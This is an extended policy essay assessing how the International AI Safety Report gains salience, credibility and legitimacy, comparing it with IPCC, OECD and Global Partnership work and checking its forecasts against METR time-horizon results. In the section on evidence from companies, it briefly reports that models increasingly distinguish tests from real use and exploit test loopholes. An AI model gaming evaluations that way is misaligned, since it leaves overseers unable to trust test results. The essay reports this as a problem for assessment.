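Unlike the Villach scientists, Bengio's group also had to deal with major developments between finishing its report and publishing it. The group stopped work on the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of earlier systems on some of the hardest tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. On 20 January 2025, nine days before the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and that anyone could download. By the time the summit opened, R1 was one of the main AI topics people wanted to discuss.

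Two shorter Key Updates came out before the second edition because, Bengio said, an annual report could not keep up with developments in AI. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It attributed recent progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computing power when answering, rather than to making them larger. This mattered to any government that used a model's size, or the computing power spent on training it, to judge how dangerous it might be. The second, in November, covered safeguards. It reported that three leading developers had added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. It also reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year.

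The Key Updates addressed one cause of low salience, which is that readers stop consulting a document once they know it is old. They were short enough for an official to read in an afternoon, and splitting them between risks and safeguards made it easier to find the relevant one. But newer evidence is more useful only to a government that plans to act on it, and the group published the updates between summits, when no known decision depended on either.

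### The Paris summit

The summit changed between the time governments requested the first full edition and the time Bengio's group delivered it. The edition was on schedule and covered the subject governments had named, so anyone who thinks that scope and timing produce salience would have expected it to succeed easily.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and divided the programme into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Only the trust theme dealt directly with the report's subject. Most of the headlines were about money. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity,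 not AI safety.

The new priorities were already visible on the day of publication. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, billed the report as a future "global handbook on AI safety". In it, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, began with economic growth and better public services before turning to safety. The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". Both welcomed the report, and Chappaz wanted the work to continue. But they presented safety largely as a condition for other goals, and a government that wants adoption has limited use for a long list of unsolved problems.

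The report had little visible effect at the summit, and the participants did not mention it in their final statement. Nobody important seems to have attacked its science. People praised the report politely and then discussed other things, which is roughly what a loss of salience, rather than credibility, should look like. The case isn't a clean test, since the United States had changed its government three weeks earlier and had its own reasons for keeping its distance. Still, better evidence or clearer writing seems unlikely to have made much difference.

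In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues warned that a narrow focus on advanced AI could frustrate countries that worried more about missing out on the technology, and they named France and China among those hoping to build up their own AI industries. They did not think a broader report would solve this, because it would take longer, give governments more to disagree about, and might lose the support of countries such as the UK and the US if they thought the discussion of risk was being diluted. No scope would have suited everyone, and the group had to choose one before it knew what the hosts in Paris would care about.

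The report stayed relevant in some places. In the same weeks, the drafters of the EU's code of practice were still working on rules for much the same risks. The British government agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home, and Bengio stayed on as chair. Governments that had publicly shifted their focus to investment apparently still wanted someone to keep track of the risks.

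Bengio's group controlled the report's scope, length and publication date, but not who would host the next summit or win the American election. In the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris, the summit agenda moved away from safety, and the group did not follow it. The second edition, published for a summit in New Delhi that was even less concerned with safety, had a narrower scope than the first. That choice makes sense if the group expected its most attentive readers to be in safety institutes and regulators' offices rather than among the summit hosts.

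AI evidence goes out of date quickly, which makes this dependence on events worse. The Villach findings were still current when a hot summer drew attention to them three years later. A report on AI published when attention is low will be partly out of date by the time attention returns, so assessors need to have something current ready whenever that happens. The Key Updates are one way of doing this. The UN scientific panel tried another in September 2026, when it published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, which governments were already worried about.

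## Credibility: how non-specialists decide whether to believe an AI report

Ministers find it much harder to tell whether a report on AI is right than whether it is relevant. To check a single claim about what a model can do, officials might have to rerun the tests, and most ministries have neither the staff nor the computers for that. So most users judge the science by who wrote the assessment, how they worked, which organisation backs them, whether other experts agree, and whether the same people have been right before.

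The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who wrote about how laypeople should choose between rival experts, thought past success might be the best evidence they have. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can check whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Goldman also pointed out that agreement among many experts adds little if they are all repeating what one of them said. The Safety Report had a famous chair and a long list of names from the start, but it needed time to build a track record.

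### The chair, the contributors and the reviewers

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's general-purpose AI. The prize is good evidence that Bengio understands how these systems learn, but weaker evidence that he is right about whether they will take people's jobs or escape human control. Hinton, who advised on both full editions, fears that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed such fears for years, so a minister could not use the prize alone to decide which of them to believe.

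The number of contributors is also less informative than it sounds, because they would not necessarily all defend every finding. Of the 96 experts whom Bengio credited in January 2025, 31 led or wrote the report, 32 were senior advisers and 33 sat on the Expert Advisory Panel. According to a disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the chair or of any individual in these groups.

The mix of contributors is more reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote a book attacking exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan advised on both full editions, and Kapoor helped to write them. Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, also advised on both, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to bring only modest economic gains. None of the writers worked for a leading AI company. It would be hard to get such a group to promote one side's view, but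 easier to recruit them all and then ignore those who disagreed.

Review should help non-specialists decide whether to believe a report. For the second edition, outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society read a consolidated version. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff can catch technical mistakes that others would miss, but they can also argue for more favourable wording about their own products. Bengio and colleagues explain that the writers used comments "where appropriate" and that the chair had ultimate responsibility for the text. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so readers can see how each disagreement was settled, but Bengio's group does not appear to do this.

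### What the OECD and the Global Partnership offer instead

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) relies on different proxies for credibility. It sets out four scenarios for AI progress, based on published evidence and consultation with experts. It has no famous chair, but it has little need for one because finance ministries have used the OECD's statistics for decades and tend to trust its name. The Safety Report had no such institution behind it, since its secretariat was in a British government body that was only months old when the work began.

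Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD to reproduce its four scenarios in their second edition. This gives each group some of the other's credibility, but an official who finds the same scenarios in both documents should not count them as two independent opinions.

*Assuring AI in 2025*, the Global Partnership on AI's paper on safety institutes by Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, gives a non-specialist less to judge it by. Few ministers will know the authors, and the partnership had merged its work with the OECD's a year earlier, so even the publisher's name needs some explanation. The paper also makes recommendations, and a wary reader may wonder whether the authors chose evidence to support them. The paper may still be as accurate on its subject as the Safety Report is, but a non-specialist official would have no way of knowing.

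These differences fit the gap in influence between the two bodies, but the chair's fame can't explain much of it. Bengio was already a famous prize-winner when he co-chaired the Global Partnership's working group on responsible AI in 2020, with the French roboticist Raja Chatila. The group worked for many of the same governments, and they paid it little attention. A famous chair may still help an assessment that already has an audience.

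### Evidence from the companies under assessment

In most sciences, a reader who can't evaluate a study can at least check whether it passed peer review. This works less well in AI, where a model may be obsolete by the time a journal publishes tests of it. Bengio's group acknowledged in its first full edition that some of its sources had not been peer-reviewed, and gave six other signs of a high-quality source. Such a source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods and why the researchers chose them, states its limitations, and has influenced other scientists.

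A specialist can check the first five by reading the source. The sixth is reputation, a proxy that even experts rely on and that works badly for new results nobody has had time to cite. The group did not say how many of the signs a source needs. The list also omits who paid for the research, which is often what a sceptical reader most wants to know.

Both editions mark that problem separately, with an asterisk beside citations of AI companies' own publications and preprints. Many citations have one, including eleven of the twelve in the second edition's table of example language systems. This is honest, but it doesn't give the reader an independent source. Tests have also become harder to interpret, whoever runs them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Users' impressions aren't a reliable substitute.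 In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%.

Outside evaluators can help non-specialists decide what to believe, if companies let them publish. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, got unusual access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing material.

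This puts almost every expert in the world in the minister's position. They can decide whether to trust METR but can't check its reasoning, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were themselves very unsure how to interpret some of what they saw. If the next Safety Report cites this assessment, readers will have to rely on its writers' trust in METR.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, relies heavily on METR. The second edition's chapter on capabilities cites one METR study, on the length of tasks that AI can complete, ten times. Fox, who helped to write both editions, calls the study's main chart a key reference for the report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Critics have questioned the study's methods, and Fox notes that one of its authors has replied that the central findings survive. A general reader can't settle that dispute, and may not realise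 how much of the chapter depends on the study.

### How the two editions handle disagreement

The first full edition tended to describe disagreement in words rather than numbers. Bengio's group wrote that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so great. This summary is fair to each view, but an official can't tell from it whether the experts split evenly or whether only a few of them hold one of the views.

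In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within a few years, AI research would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% on the assumption that AI had started to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

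These answers are more useful, partly because they give a clue to the reasons for doubt. The forecasters thought such a large speed-up unlikely even on the assumption that AI could already outperform researchers on month-long projects, so they doubted more than whether such systems will exist soon. A small pilot study can't show what the whole field thinks, and a percentage can make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. But a minister can at least see that neither group thought the event likely or negligible.

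### The charge of alarmism

The sharpest criticism on record came from Ireland's representative on the report's own Expert Advisory Panel, who objected to the interim version's negative tone. A critic could go further and point out that Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed a 2023 public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several writers of the second edition also came from organisations that mainly study severe risks from AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. People who choose that work are probably more worried about AI than the average computer scientist.

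Bengio's group answered part of this criticism in the first full edition, where it wrote that AI's benefits were vast but outside the report's scope, and that policymakers would have to consider them too. It is also hard to accuse the group of an obsession with catastrophe, because loss of control took up ten of the edition's about 95 pages on risks, and environmental damage took up eleven. The edition also had long sections on bias, privacy and copyright, which critics usually say "doomers" neglect.

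That defence is weaker for the second edition, which dropped all of these subjects. The share of the pages on risks given to loss of control and biological and chemical weapons rose from about 20% in the first edition to nearly 30% in the second. Bengio and colleagues reply that they chose risks at the frontier because the evidence there is thinnest, that other assessments cover the rest, and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it only helps people who read the other assessments. An official who reads one AI report a year will get a gloomier picture in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of an editorial decision.

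### Checking the 2025 edition against METR's results

By November 2026 enough time had passed to check some of the group's statements. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

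In January 2025, Bengio's group reported that, according to most experts, general-purpose AI could not yet carry out long projects independently, such as programming or research that takes several days. This was clearly right at the time, since the best models had a horizon of about an hour that March. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For programming tasks with checkable answers, the experts' claim was out of date in less than two years.

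The November estimate of 27 hours is only approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The estimated speed of progress hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is longer than a working day, though calling it several days would be an exaggeration.

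Another worry is that a tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but the rise from one hour to 27 hours happened above that range, so this effect didn't inflate it.

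The experts' statement has held up better for research that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who helped write the Safety Report's statements on capabilities or at least worked with those who did, was not surprised. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this part of the statement may not hold up either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results.

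Ordinary work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The companies count different tasks in different ways, so the exact ratios probably don't mean much. But a gap that large suggests that an employer who gave a model three days' work in November 2026 would often have been disappointed. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that the test tasks left out many complications of real software work.

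The first full edition's main statement about the future was that capabilities might advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", which no result could have contradicted. Bengio was a little bolder in the note he added about o3, the OpenAI model announced after the group had finished writing. He thought its results were evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and admitted that he had recently thought one of the tests was out of reach. Progress did accelerate. Bengio was more informative in a page written in a hurry than the group had been after months of review, probably because he did not have to find wording that 95 other people could accept.

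In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues projected that if the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Kinniment and colleagues have since found a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the 50% horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. If it had doubled every seven months, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, not 27.

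The 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon in late 2025. If that is still roughly true, models can now complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time, so the projection for 2027 has come true slightly early and the one for 2030 looks years too late. The OECD's scenarios have held up less well. In the most pessimistic of the four, progress hits fundamental limits soon after 2025, and METR's results show no sign of that.

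The 2025 edition was about right on what AI could do at the time, but it underestimated how quickly that would change. This is a narrow test, because much of the Safety Report's later evidence on capabilities also comes from METR, and because a group can be right about how fast AI improves and still wrong about how dangerous it is. But critics who suspected Bengio's group of exaggerating would have expected it to overestimate progress.

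The result may do little for the group's credibility with ministers, since it mostly avoided predictions that they could check. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that could be checked. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra thought the forecast had been much too conservative. The November figure was 27. An official who understood nothing about how METR runs its tests could still compare the two numbers.

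## Legitimacy: who took part and whose concerns counted

Users of an assessment judge its fairness separately from the expertise behind it. A forecast that comes true can persuade an official that the assessors know their subject, but it can't show that they treated the official's country fairly. One of the fiercest disputes of the IPCC's first decade was more about fairness than arithmetic.

For the IPCC's second assessment, in the mid-1990s, economists had to put a money value on the damage from climate change, including deaths. *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies* (Miller and Erickson) explains that they based the value of a life on what people earn and what they would pay to avoid dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death on average, which values a life at $1 million. If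 people in a poorer country could spare only $1 each, the same calculation would give $100,000. The IPCC's economists arrived at a gap of about this size between rich and poor countries.

In mid-1995 the head of India's delegation to the climate treaty talks wrote to the other delegates rejecting this logic. Leading scientists and campaigners denounced the draft chapter in letters to *Nature* and several British newspapers.

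A person can accept every number in such a calculation and still reject the result. Poor people pay less to avoid risks because they have less money, but they can object to an international body treating this as a measure of how much their deaths matter.

In practice, people don't judge credibility and legitimacy separately. Miller and Erickson write that the episode damaged the IPCC's credibility, especially in developing countries, though in the framework's terms much of what it lost was legitimacy. Some critics also attacked the method itself, which is partly a scientific complaint. Anyone who thinks the IPCC has undervalued their life will probably also trust it less about sea levels.

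### Why global assessments had little influence in India

Most early research on the influence of such assessments covered industrialised countries, but Frank Biermann studied India, as a pivotal developing country, in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* (1999). He found that global assessments had a small effect on Indian policy and gave three main reasons: global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had too little independent research on them, and few experts from developing countries had taken part in the assessments.

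The lack of participation is mainly a problem of legitimacy. The low ranking on the agenda is a problem of salience, and having few domestic researchers affects credibility because the country has trouble checking what foreign experts claim. India had all three problems at once, so a study of India alone can't show how much more influence the assessments would have had with more Indian authors.

Biermann's proposals covered all three. He wanted assessors to pay more attention to social and economic conditions in developing countries, include more experts from those countries and help build up their research. He also wanted assessments to be ongoing and able to adapt, like the IPCC's, instead of single efforts like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

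In a companion paper, *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000), Biermann asked whether the assessments were biased against developing countries. Many parts did not seem biased, but in some cases the experts had left out information, framed a problem or chosen a method in a way that harmed those countries or ignored their interests. He argued that even a limited number of such cases could contribute to a general suspicion of "international science". If so, a few biased passages can damage the standing of a mostly fair report.

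The IPCC changed its selection rules, which now call for at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more, on each chapter. In 2001 it also divided the world into ten regions and gave each a chapter on the effects of climate change there. Miller and Erickson thought these chapters did little to let in other ways of reasoning about risk, because the regional authors took their data from global models, used only peer-reviewed studies and covered the same topics in the same order. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment gave local teams more freedom by inviting them to propose their own studies and providing seed money for those that met a few general criteria.

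### The countries on the Expert Advisory Panel

Britain effectively decided which governments would have a say in the Safety Report when it sent out invitations to the Bletchley summit. According to the official membership list for Bengio's panel, the 30 invited nations could each nominate a member, as could the UN, the EU and the OECD. In its press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government described the panel's expertise as coming from Britain, the United States, China, France, South Korea and "other leading AI nations". That description fits Singapore better than Rwanda, and it suggests that the organisers cared more about including countries that build AI than others that will be affected by it.

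The table sorts the nominating countries by the World Bank's income groups.

| Edition | Countries | High income | Middle income | Low income | Organisations | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 30 | 19 | 10 | 1 | EU, UN | Yes |
| January 2025 | 30 | 19 | 10 | 1 | EU, OECD, UN | Yes |
| February 2026 | 29 | 18 | 10 | 1 | EU, OECD, UN | No |

The middle-income countries are Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Türkiye and Ukraine, and the low-income country is Rwanda. High-income countries have nearly two-thirds of the national seats and about a sixth of the world's people. More than 160 UN member states have never had a nominee of their own.

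The panel gives only technical feedback, so the choice of writers probably matters more. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, none from an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, is from an institution in Asia. The 24 senior advisers are slightly more mixed, with four from universities in Brazil, Chile and China.

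The group has done better with outside reviewers. In the interim version, Bengio thanked five organisations, all based in the UK, for their comments and explained that there had been little time to consult anyone else. Nineteen civil society groups reviewed the 2025 edition, and 30 reviewed the 2026 edition. The newcomers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab and companies from Kenya and Rwanda.

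### The missing American nominee

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the panel for both the interim version and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. By July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, held the American seat. The Second Key Update to the 2025 edition, published that November, still had a panel from 30 countries. The panel list in the February 2026 edition does not include the United States.

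Bengio has confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. Its absence is not a clerical gap. When Australia and the Philippines were between nominees in July 2025, the list had "Awaiting nomination" beside their names.

The US government has not given a reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's request for one. The government may have disliked the content, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the Trump administration stood out at the New Delhi summit a few weeks later for opposing centralised regulation of AI. But the Safety Report does not recommend any regulation, and the United States was willing to endorse the summit's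 declaration.

A general retreat seems the more likely explanation, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. Nothing suggests that American officials thought the process unfair. They were represented and saw drafts, at least ten of the 33 writers worked at American institutions, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the text. If the withdrawal reduced the report's influence in Washington, the cause was probably a change in what the government wanted.

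### Ireland's dissent and the missing benefits

Unlike the United States, Ireland put its objections on record and stayed on the panel. Before publishing the interim version, the secretariat showed the panel a nearly final draft and offered to record any remaining disagreements. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was the only one of the 32 members to have any recorded.

Seoighe did not dispute any finding, but worried that the negative tone might lead readers to conclude that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In a separate note, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and to consider regulation as well as technical fixes. Seoighe also called the absence of human rights assessments "a significant omission".

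These are mostly complaints about legitimacy, because they concern what the writers chose to consider. The group addressed some of them in the 2026 edition, which covers manipulation and human autonomy and discusses at length how institutions manage risk. But neither full edition has a section on education or human rights, or one for dissenting views. Nobody else may have wanted to dissent, or the group may have stopped offering the option. The reason matters because a published objection shows outsiders that members could disagree.

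Poorer countries have a different reason to dislike a report that covers only risks. A government whose citizens barely use AI may worry most about being left out, and may see a long list of dangers as an argument for keeping the technology in the countries that already have it. Bengio's group said openly that it left out most of AI's benefits, but that doesn't help a minister who needs to know whether AI could make up for a shortage of doctors.

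Access got some attention at first. The interim version had about a page on the global AI divide, and Bengio wrote that the subject deserved more detail next time. The January 2025 edition had four pages on the divide in AI research and development. The 2026 edition has no section on this divide, though it reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

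The group therefore dropped the section from the edition it published for a summit in India. In its foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data, a subject the report hardly covers. Bengio and colleagues expected the UN scientific panel to deal with such broader concerns. That panel has members from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda, according to the policy institute IISD.

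### Whether a seat gives a country a say

More seats for poorer countries might not have changed much. The IPCC has had rules on geographical balance for years, but the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that 42% of authors on several recent IPCC reports came from Europe and another 19% from North America and the Caribbean. Less than a third came from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined, where more than three-quarters of the world's people live.

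Even equal numbers would not settle whose knowledge counts. CIPS's *Whose Views?* points out that economists and engineers dominate the IPCC's author team, while sociologists, geographers and political scientists are few and on the margins of the networks through which authors work together. An economist from Delhi may have more in common with an economist from London than with an Indian sociologist who studies how households use energy.

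The same problem is probably worse in AI, where a few companies and universities produce most of the evidence. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* acknowledges that most tests of AI models are only in English, so they may overstate what the models can do in other languages. Rwanda's nominee can point out that this leaves Kinyarwanda speakers with little idea of how well a model will work for them. But the writers can only summarise existing research, so a comment on a draft won't fill that gap.

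Reading and criticising hundreds of technical pages also takes time. Kenya's seat passed from one ministry official to another and back between May 2024 and July 2025. Several rich countries changed their nominees too, but they have more specialists to brief the new person.

Even a nominal seat gives a government early sight of the text and a chance to object, and makes the result harder to dismiss later as foreign work. Biermann called greater participation an urgent first step towards legitimacy, and paired it with support for research in developing countries. The Safety Report has widened participation somewhat but, as a review of existing evidence, can do very little to support that research.

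### Which audiences the Safety Report may have lost

Compared with its rivals, the Safety Report's panel is quite open to poorer countries and to China. When the 2025 edition came out, five of the panel's 30 countries were in the World Bank's two poorest income groups: India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. None of the OECD's 38 members were. The merged Global Partnership on AI consisted of the OECD's members and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Of these, only India and Senegal were in the two poorest groups. China belonged to neither organisation, but it has had a nominee on the panel from the beginning.

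That openness does little to explain why the report has had more influence than the Global Partnership on AI. The governments that ignored the partnership's expert reports were its own members. They had chosen its topics and paid for its work, so they are very unlikely to have ignored the reports because they felt excluded.

The OECD is a harder case for the view that broad participation is necessary, because it has the most restricted membership of the three and the clearest effect on law. The framework can partly account for this, since the legislators who copied the OECD's definition were American and European, and the United States and most EU countries are members. But in June 2019 the G20, which includes non-members China, India and Indonesia, also endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Those three governments apparently had little trouble accepting the OECD's ideas in a forum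 where they had a vote.

There is no sign that European regulators or the AI safety institutes doubted the Safety Report's legitimacy, and nearly all of their governments had nominees. The report is absent from the Paris and New Delhi texts, but the other priorities of the hosts, France and India, explain this better than unfairness does. Each country had a nominee, and a minister from each wrote or signed a foreword.

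Any real loss of legitimacy is most likely among the 160 or so countries without a nominee. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration were among them, but the declaration is weak evidence of what they thought of the report.

Comparing similar countries would be more useful. Kenya has a nominee and Ghana does not, so a researcher could ask officials in both whether they had used the report, and for what. Nobody appears to have done this. Even if Kenyan officials had used it more, fairness would be only one possible reason. Panel members are also expected to promote the findings at home, and Ghana has no member to do this.

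## Boundary work: who decides what in an assessment

What Kenya gains from its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel depends on what a panel member can decide. In any assessment, someone has to choose the questions, weigh the evidence, word the findings and say what they mean for policy. Someone also has to settle which of these jobs belong to scientists and which to policymakers. Scholars use the term "boundary work" for drawing, maintaining and bridging the line between the two roles.

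### How people draw the line

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice and what they gain from doing so, whereas philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates the two. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian London who wanted more public support for research. Tyndall's rivals were clergymen, who credited national prayers with the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid, and self-taught engineers, who many people thought had built the steam engines and telegraphs without help from science.

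Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy. He even supported a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and to compare death rates before and after. When he argued against the engineers, he presented science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Neither description was false, and he used whichever suited the argument.

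In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, Jasanoff (1987) studied similar manoeuvres in American disputes over cancer-causing chemicals. Opponents of a new rule criticise the science in detail, but the regulator still needs a plausible scientific case for the final decision. The name given to a question therefore matters because it affects who answers it. Scientists decide how likely a chemical is to cause cancer if that counts as "risk assessment", and officials decide how much danger the public should accept if that counts as "risk management". Jasanoff found that the people involved used such terms to claim the right to interpret the science in ways that served their own interests.

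Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, cites later work by Jasanoff which found that a blurred boundary between scientists and officials can produce better policymaking than a strict separation. The danger of blurring it is that politicians will distort the science, or that experts will pass off political choices as technical ones.

Guston's solution was the boundary organisation. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes such an organisation as one that helps people create things both sides can use, brings in participants from both sides along with professional mediators, and answers separately to each side. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had Democrats and Republicans on its board. Its staff had to satisfy two parties that disagreed, so they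 stayed neutral and wrote studies that either could use. A new Republican Congress closed the office in 1995 anyway, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, got half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the car industry. In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review found that its research was high-quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Answering to both sides may make an organisation more credible and legitimate, but it doesn't guarantee salience.

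### The Nebraska aquifer model

The clearest case of boundary work in the Global Environmental Assessment project's research concerns the aquifer under the US High Plains. Farmers depend on it for irrigation, and water levels have been falling since at least the 1940s. When one farm pumps more, less water is left for its neighbours.

In southwest Nebraska, a water management district covering several counties has worked on groundwater maps and models since the 1970s. Its main partner is the county extension agent, whose job is to connect farmers with researchers at the state university. Cash and colleagues describe how the work was divided. Farmers, the district and state water managers set the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey did the complex modelling. University researchers added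 economics and crop science, and the district's technicians measured the water in local wells.

The district manager and the extension agent mediated by passing the farmers' questions to the scientists and explaining the results to the farmers, but they left the scientists in control of their research and its peer review. Both had good reason not to take sides. A locally elected board could fire the district manager, who also had to follow state regulations. The extension agent worked for the university, but an elected county committee could recommend the agent's dismissal.

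Several water districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping, but they had no model they could use to persuade farmers that limits were worthwhile or to find out which limits would work. They then began to build links with universities and state agencies.

The research behind this case is fairly thorough. David Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, officials and farmers, and surveyed 220 extension agents. But the comparison between Nebraska and Texas can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in state water law. The evidence is also mainly about whether people could build a model they trusted, not whether they saved water.

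From this and their other cases, Cash and colleagues drew six functions that help to manage a boundary:

- accountability to people on both sides
- shared objects, such as a model or report, that each side can use for its own purposes
- participation from both sides
- mediation between conflicting interests
- translation of jargon and technical results
- coordination of people with different expertise

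Scientific findings can be hard to translate for the people who need them. In southern Africa, forecasters struggled to present the probability of a drought in a way farmers could use. A Pacific centre for El Niño forecasts did better by holding regular meetings, where local water managers learned to read the forecasts and told the scientists which ones they needed.

It is unclear how much of this works for a global assessment. Nebraska had one aquifer and a fairly small group of users who could meet in a room, while the users of the Safety Report include governments competing with one another over AI. Clark, Tomich and colleagues later concluded that different kinds of boundary work need different arrangements for participation and governance. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* argues that the idea of boundary organisations is a poor fit for international bodies,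 and that politicians are more likely to distort science than scientists are to take over politics.

### How Bengio's group produces an edition

Governments made the first decisions about the Safety Report. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on the last day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a narrow review of existing research on frontier AI. They also agreed that it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations and would come out before the next summit.

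Accounts differ on who wrote the detailed rules. The UK government (2025) says the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on them, while Pouget and colleagues wrote that Britain had set them unilaterally. Both may be right, since the panel's members could have accepted rules that British officials had drafted. Britain published the rules on 1 February 2024, the day it announced the panel.

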